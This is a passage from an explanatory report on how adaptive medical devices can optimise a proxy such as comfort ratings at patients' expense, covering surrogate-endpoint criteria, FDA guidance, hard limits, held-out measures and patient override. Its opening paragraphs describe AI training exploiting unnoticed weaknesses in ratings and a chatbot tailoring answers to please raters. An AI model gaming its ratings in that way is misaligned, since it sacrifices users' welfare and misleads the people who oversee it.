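In hospitals, the incentive had to work through doctors, who have professional aims and know that opioids can cause addiction. Many probably ignored the small financial reward. But doctors could also prescribe opioids in the mistaken belief that this would raise satisfaction scores. Patients would then bear the risk without any improvement in the scores, and an official who monitored only the scores would see nothing unusual.

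Training doesn't depend on what anybody believes about the reward, so it can exploit a weakness in the ratings that no developer has noticed. It also doesn't account for the user's welfare unless the developers include that in the reward. The simulated therapist exploited a gain that would be too small for most hospital managers to pursue.

Hospitals and chatbots also differ in what they can learn about the person giving the rating. Hospitals' payments depended on the combined answers of many patients, so they had little reason to single out the few who were easiest to please. A chatbot can adjust its answer to clues in each conversation. An implant that tunes itself to one patient's ratings is similar, because it can learn what makes that patient give a higher score.

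## Safeguards for real devices

An implant that can learn what makes one patient give high ratings would be safer if researchers first checked that raising those ratings benefits the patient. In SERVE-HF, the breathing index looked like a sound target, but more patients died in the treated group than in the control group.

### Testing the proxy before use

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate endpoint must do to replace the real outcome in a trial. A valid test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. Statisticians usually turn this into four criteria:

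1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the outcome.
4. Among patients with the same surrogate value, those who had the treatment do no better or worse than those who didn't.

The fourth criterion means that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. Suppose that 20% of patients with a low breathing index die within some period, compared with 40% of those with a high one. Without a machine, 25% of patients have a low index, so 35% die. The machine raises the share with a low index to 80%. If the criterion holds, 24% of the machine group should die. If 38% die, the machine must affect survival in a way the index doesn't capture.

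The criteria are difficult to use. The second requires a trial large enough to detect an effect on the outcome, which researchers hoped to avoid by using a surrogate. A small trial may also fail to detect a violation of the fourth. The comparison in the fourth isn't randomised, so a patient who reaches a low index without a machine may have a stronger heart than one who needs the machine to reach it.

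Later statisticians, notably Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues in 2000, distinguished two relationships between a surrogate and an outcome. Among individuals, patients with better surrogate values may have better outcomes. Across trials, treatments that improve the surrogate more may also improve the outcome more. These relationships can point in opposite directions. Suppose researchers test four breathing machines, each in its own trial, and in every trial patients with a lower index are less likely to die.

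| Machine | Fall in index (events an hour) | Change in death rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −4 |
| B | 15 | −1 |
| C | 22 | +2 |
| D | 30 | +5 |

The comparison across trials favours machine A, but a manufacturer that looked only at individual patients would conclude that a low index is good and sell machine D.

An adaptive device chooses between treatments, so its designer needs to know how treatments' effects on the proxy relate to their effects on the outcome across trials. Estimating this takes many trials that measured both, and for most devices they don't exist. For adaptive ventilators in heart failure there are two large ones, SERVE-HF and ADVENT-HF, which are too few to test the relationship because a straight line fits any two points.

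Even a proxy's good record across trials applies only to treatments that work in a similar way. If ten drugs lower blood pressure by relaxing the arteries and all prevent strokes, an eleventh drug of the same kind probably will too, but a nerve stimulator that lowers blood pressure by slowing the heart might not. An adaptive device's program may also start raising the proxy in a new way after the validation study has ended. Researchers therefore have to test the proxy across all the settings the program can reach, or engineers have to limit the program to the settings the researchers tested.

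An easier check is to write out how the measure is causally linked to the goal. Manheim calls this causal forethought, and gives the example of a college that records attendance. More students may come to class, but nothing is gained if the extra students sleep or disrupt it. The designer of a breathing machine could list the ways the program might raise the comfort rating and ask what each does to the throat. This would have caught the drift towards low pressure, but it can't catch problems that nobody thinks to list.

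### Limits inside the controller

Engineers can also limit the damage from a proxy that turns out to be wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices such as insulin pumps and ventilators that adjust themselves using a sensor on the patient. It recommends that manufacturers consider upper and lower limits on the output, on the total delivered over time and on the rate of change. The total should include treatment that the body hasn't yet responded to. Without that limit, an insulin pump might keep adding doses because glucose was still high twenty minutes after the first one, and the doses would later take effect together.

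Hard limits are the main protection against extremal failure. Unlike the training penalties in the insulin experiments, they don't require a good reference policy. But they don't prevent harm within the permitted range, and the harm in SERVE-HF may have occurred at the machine's default pressures. The limits also have to suit the individual patient.

A controller that works well can hide a patient's decline. Suppose a ventilator holds a patient's blood oxygen at 94% all night, but has to raise the oxygen in the air supply from 30% to 70% to do it. The nurse sees a steady 94%, whereas without the automation blood oxygen would have fallen and set off an alarm. The FDA warns about this and recommends that devices display how much treatment they have delivered and give a warning when their output stays at its maximum for longer than expected. Staff should therefore watch the controller's output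 as well as the proxy.

Implants need separate safeguards against artefacts, the electrical interference that stimulation adds to their recordings. *Concurrent stimulation and sensing in bi-directional brain interfaces* (Ansó, Benjaber and colleagues, 2022) examines implants that record and stimulate at the same time. The brain's signals are a few millionths of a volt, while the interference can reach thousandths. An abrupt change in stimulation creates interference at many frequencies, including the one the device monitors. The device can misclassify this interference as disease activity and change the stimulation again. In a badly configured implant, the stimulation cycled up and down regardless of the patient's brain activity.

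Ansó and colleagues combined several remedies:

- The amplifier ignores its input for up to 2.5 milliseconds around each pulse.
- The control program ignores readings for a longer period after each change in stimulation.
- The stimulation changes more gradually.
- The recording contacts sit on either side of the stimulating one, so that interference reaches both about equally and mostly cancels when the device subtracts one signal from the other.

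The cancellation was imperfect because the electrical properties of paired contacts typically differed by 15% to 20%. Even so, once the settings were corrected, a fast adaptive program ran without reacting to interference it had produced. This is good evidence about the electronics, but it doesn't show that patients' symptoms improved.

Fast stimulators target bursts of beta activity that last about half a second to a second, so a device that ignores its readings for that long after each change can miss the next burst. Slower controllers, which adjust over minutes, are easier to protect but can't respond to single bursts. No filter helps when the reading is accurate but no longer tracks the symptoms.

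### When a second measure helps

Manheim suggests combining several imperfect measures to reduce the weaknesses of each. This works only if the measures go wrong in different ways. Suppose a program compares settings A and B of a powered leg brace, whose real benefits are 6 and 4 out of 10. Setting B also warms the skin, which adds three points to the comfort rating that don't reflect real benefit, so the patient rates A at 6 and B at 7. The designers add a question about how relaxed the leg feels, but warmth raises that score too, so the ratings are again 6 and 7 and the average still favours B.

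If the designers add a walking test instead, which warmth doesn't affect, A averages 6 and B averages 5.5, so the program chooses A. But a large enough error can still outweigh one unbiased measure. If warmth added five points to comfort, B would average 6.5 and the program would choose B.

A stricter rule would forbid any change that lowers either measure. A patient who started on A would then stay there, however pleasant the warmth was. But noise makes this rule very restrictive. If designers use four measures with independent errors and a new setting is exactly as good as the old one, at least one measure will fall by chance about 94% of the time. The rule therefore needs a margin for noise, and a program can drift within that margin.

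Two electrodes on one lead pick up much of the same interference when the patient moves, so the second adds little protection against it. The FDA suggests adding sensors for redundancy or further information, but recommends that manufacturers check each one for accuracy, delay, drift and interference. A program tuned for two aims at once, as in the exoskeleton experiments, can still worsen whatever neither aim covers.

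Manheim also discusses three defences against people who game a metric: keeping it secret, choosing it at random, and choosing it after the event. Randomness does little against a learning program. If a device draws one of three measures each week and learns over many weeks, it will maximise roughly their average. Choosing the measure afterwards prevents the program from aiming at it, but lets a manufacturer pick whichever result looks best. Secrecy carries over well to devices, because engineers can withhold a measure from the program. The patient can still know about it, which avoids most of the unfairness that Manheim associates with secret metrics.

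### A safe default

When a closed-loop device detects a fault, it needs a safe way to keep operating. The FDA calls this a *fallback mode* and gives the example of a drug pump whose sensor comes loose. The pump alerts the user and continues at a preset rate. Before automatic control resumes, it prompts the user to enter any treatment the patient had in the meantime, so that it can still enforce its limits on the total dose. For a Parkinson's stimulator, the obvious fallback is the patient's earlier continuous setting, since switching off would bring the symptoms back.

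A fallback protects against broken sensors much better than against Goodhart's law. Software can detect a loose sensor. But when a breathing machine gets excellent comfort ratings by letting the throat close, every component is working and the proxy has improved, so nothing triggers the fallback and someone outside the control loop has to notice the problem. The FDA warns, however, that people who supervise automation tend to trust it too much, check it less often and lose the skill to take over.

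### Catching a loss of function

That person could check a held-out measure, such as an occasional night in a sleep laboratory, a relative's account of the patient's behaviour, or performance without the device, as Bose proposes for meditation wearables.

Suppose a program tunes a spinal stimulator to a patient's daily comfort rating. Every two weeks the clinic also measures how far the patient walks along a corridor in six minutes, but never gives the result to the program. The patient averaged 400 metres in four tests before the tuning began. The standard deviation between tests is 15 metres. The clinic decides in advance to review the treatment if two tests in a row fall more than 25 metres below the starting average.

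| Week | Average comfort rating | Distance walked (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 400 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 409 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 396 |
| 6 | 7.1 | 371 |
| 8 | 7.6 | 362 |

The walking test result first crosses the limit in week 6 and again in week 8, although the treatment would seem to be going very well from the ratings alone. The clinic therefore stops the tuning and returns the stimulator to its original setting. If the patient soon walks 395 metres again, and the distance drops once more when the clinic briefly restores the new setting, the stimulator is probably responsible. If the distance stays low on the original setting, the clinic should look for another cause, such as a worsening hip.

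The rule requires two low results in a row because one is weak evidence. If nothing had changed, a single test would still fall below the limit about 7% of the time, so acting on single results would cause nearly two false alarms a year. Two tests in a row would fall below it only about 1% of the time. Requiring two results also slows the response. If the patient had really lost 40 metres, the first two tests would both fall below the limit only about two-thirds of the time, and otherwise the clinic would have to wait for later tests.

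Each test result has to be compared with the original distance. A patient who lost 5 metres every fortnight would never look much worse than at the previous test, but would lose 130 metres in a year. A rise in comfort shouldn't cancel the review, though it should influence what happens next. An informed patient may reasonably decide that less pain is worth a shorter walk.

Some events should prompt a review without waiting for a second result: a fall, a request to stop, a relative's report of a marked change in mood, or an output that stays at its limit for days. Any software update that changes how the program chooses settings should also prompt a review.

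Held-out measures also have weaknesses. People often walk further as they get used to the test, which can hide a real loss. A walking test doesn't measure sleep or mood. And a measure can stop being held out without anyone intending it. If a company compares 20 versions of its software on the walking test and sells the best, the test has become a target for the company, even though no version of the software received the results. Some of the winner's lead would also be luck, as with the best-rated of many noisy settings. The company would then need a new measure, or at least new patients, to judge the winner fairly.

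### Comparing settings in one patient

A clinic can learn more by planning the return to the old setting in advance. In a *single-patient trial*, one person tries each treatment in random order, ideally without knowing which is on. This design suits adaptive devices because the program may treat each patient differently, so an average across patients can hide harm to one of them.

A Dutch pilot study will use this design to test adaptive brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. Its registration, which Syfrah (2025) reproduces, plans for 30 patients at hospitals in Amsterdam and Maastricht. Each will spend between two and seven days at home on each of three settings:

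- their original continuous stimulation
- continuous stimulation after clinicians have optimised it
- optimised adaptive stimulation

The patients won't know the order. At the end they will choose the setting they prefer, and this choice is the main outcome. The researchers will also record quality of life, symptom diaries, involuntary movements, the patient's most bothersome symptom, and short questionnaires during the day. According to the registration, the study should finish in June 2027.

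The second setting is the most useful feature because it helps separate the benefit of adaptive stimulation from the benefit of extra programming, which Busch and colleagues' study couldn't do. If the Dutch patients like optimised continuous stimulation as much as adaptive stimulation, careful programming would be the more likely reason for any improvement.

The design is weaker as a check on Goodhart's law. The main outcome is the patient's preference, which can depend on mood as well as movement. The researchers can use the diaries and questionnaires to look for patients who prefer a setting on which they function worse, but most of those measures are also self-reports. The registration describes blinding only for the order of the settings, so the staff may know which one is on. The study also enrols only patients with a usable brain signal, which leaves out some of those for whom the proxy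 works worst.

If each patient tries each setting for only one period, their individual result is also uncertain. A patient who couldn't tell the three settings apart would still choose the adaptive one a third of the time. Repeating the comparison would help. If a patient compared two settings in six separate pairs of weeks and couldn't tell them apart, they would have only about a 3% chance of preferring the same one every time, but the test would take twelve weeks.

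Single-patient trials work only when the effects appear and fade quickly, so they suit tremor, pain and walking. They couldn't have revealed the deaths in SERVE-HF, and they can't detect joint damage that takes years to develop. Turning the device off for part of the trial can also be dangerous or distressing, so it is usually better to compare the new setting with the old one.

### Override and goals agreed in advance

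Patients can stop some failures themselves if they can overrule the device. For *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues (2020) interviewed 23 researchers, 57% of whom raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control over stimulation. One suggested that the device could alert patients before it turned itself down and let them refuse the change. Another wanted patients to be able to switch the device on and off but not adjust it, because with any stimulation of the reward system "there's potential for self-abuse".

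One device could combine both suggestions. Patients could always return to an agreed safe setting, but they would need a clinician to go above the usual range. This would protect someone who dislikes what the program has done, but not the man with OCD who felt wonderful at 4 volts, because he did not want to overrule it. Researchers in the interviews also worried that patients might not notice an inappropriate automatic change.

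If a patient who used to override the device once a month now does so every day, the program has probably gone wrong, even if the ratings are good. FDA recommends that closed-loop devices log user inputs, clinicians' interventions and switches between modes. These logs would let a clinic spot the increase. But if engineers train the program to reduce overrides, the number of overrides is no longer a useful warning, because the program might make changes too gradually for the patient to object.

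A device can also change the standards by which patients judge it, and goals agreed before treatment help guard against this. The patient with the spinal stimulator might agree with the clinic that treatment should let her walk to the shops twice a week, and that the clinic will ask her husband about her mood every month. Such goals are less prone to drift than ratings, because whether she walked to the shops doesn't depend on her current idea of what counts as 7 out of 10.

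The conversation may also reveal that people want different things. The patient may care most about pain, the clinic about walking and her husband about her temper, and no algorithm can settle that conflict by collecting more data. Manheim recommends structured discussion in such cases, to reach a compromise everyone can accept rather than the best possible score.

An agreement made in advance shouldn't bind the patient. One patient described by de Haan and colleagues began to discover what she wanted only after treatment. If a patient stops walking to the shops because she has taken up swimming, the clinic should change the goal. If she has stopped caring about going out, the old goal gives the clinic a reason to ask why. Support for setting goals in advance comes mostly from reasoning and single cases, so it is weaker than the evidence for hard limits or artefact rejection, which engineers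 can test directly.

### What US guidance asks for

FDA's guidance documents are recommendations, but the underlying law requires manufacturers to show that their devices are safe and effective. Three of these documents are relevant to adaptive devices, and each covers a different part of the problem.

The 2023 FDA guidance on closed-loop devices is most detailed on sensors. It recommends that manufacturers measure how well the signal tracks the bodily variable they want to control, in the patients who will use the device, and quantify where it stops doing so. Its example is a machine that gives oxygen to newborns, which should control the oxygen in the arteries but has to rely on a clip that estimates it through the skin. FDA also recommends that manufacturers consider changes in the patient over time, other effects of the treatment, and drift in the sensor. If doctors normally assess the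 whole patient but the device uses one number, the manufacturer should identify that difference.

FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices covers how well a device senses and controls the body, but has much less on whether that control improves the patient's health. A ventilator like the one in SERVE-HF could measure airflow accurately, hold it on target and meet its technical specifications even if more patients died with it than without it. FDA leaves the design of clinical studies to other guidance and advises manufacturers to discuss machine learning with the agency. It notes that implants may raise further questions, such as the effects of long-term use. The guidance also defines closed-loop devices by their physiological sensors, so a device that tuned itself only to comfort ratings would probably fall outside it.

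FDA's 2022 guidance on patient-reported outcomes in device studies recommends that manufacturers define what they want to measure, explain the questionnaire's role in the study, and provide evidence that it measures the outcome reliably in the patients concerned. A pain scale validated this way for judging a device could still become misleading once a program had spent a year finding settings that improved the score.

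The third document, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is the current guidance on planning future changes to devices that use AI. Normally a manufacturer needs FDA's permission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, FDA can instead approve a plan for specified changes in advance. Under the guidance, a plan should describe the changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks.

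FDA had set out the details in a December 2024 version. The manufacturer should set its acceptance criteria beforehand, test each change on data the developers couldn't use for training, and abandon any change that fails. FDA is willing to consider software that updates itself or adapts differently to each patient, and suggests that manufacturers limit automatic updates. It also asks whether they have a plan for restoring an earlier version of the software.

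To guard against slow decline, manufacturers should compare each new version with the original device as well as with the version before it. If ten updates each reduced patients' function by 1%, every one might pass a comparison with its predecessor, but together they would reduce function by almost 10%.

In one of its hypothetical examples, FDA comes closest to asking whether the proxy still tracks benefit to the patient. A program recommends ventilator settings, and its manufacturer retrains it to keep the volume of each breath within a narrower range. Steadier breaths are a proxy, and the manufacturer also checks the new version against patients' outcomes and adverse events, using criteria set in advance. FDA doesn't make this check a general rule. For other devices, the manufacturer proposes its own measures of performance and has to explain how they show that the modified device is safe.

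The guidance also covers changes to the AI model. A stimulator could raise a patient's settings a little every week for years without any change to its approved program, so the plan's tests would probably never apply.

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how it should evaluate and monitor medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that guidance on AI is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. A manufacturer can already include a held-out measure of function in its change plan and have the device return to its earlier settings if that measure falls below a set limit.
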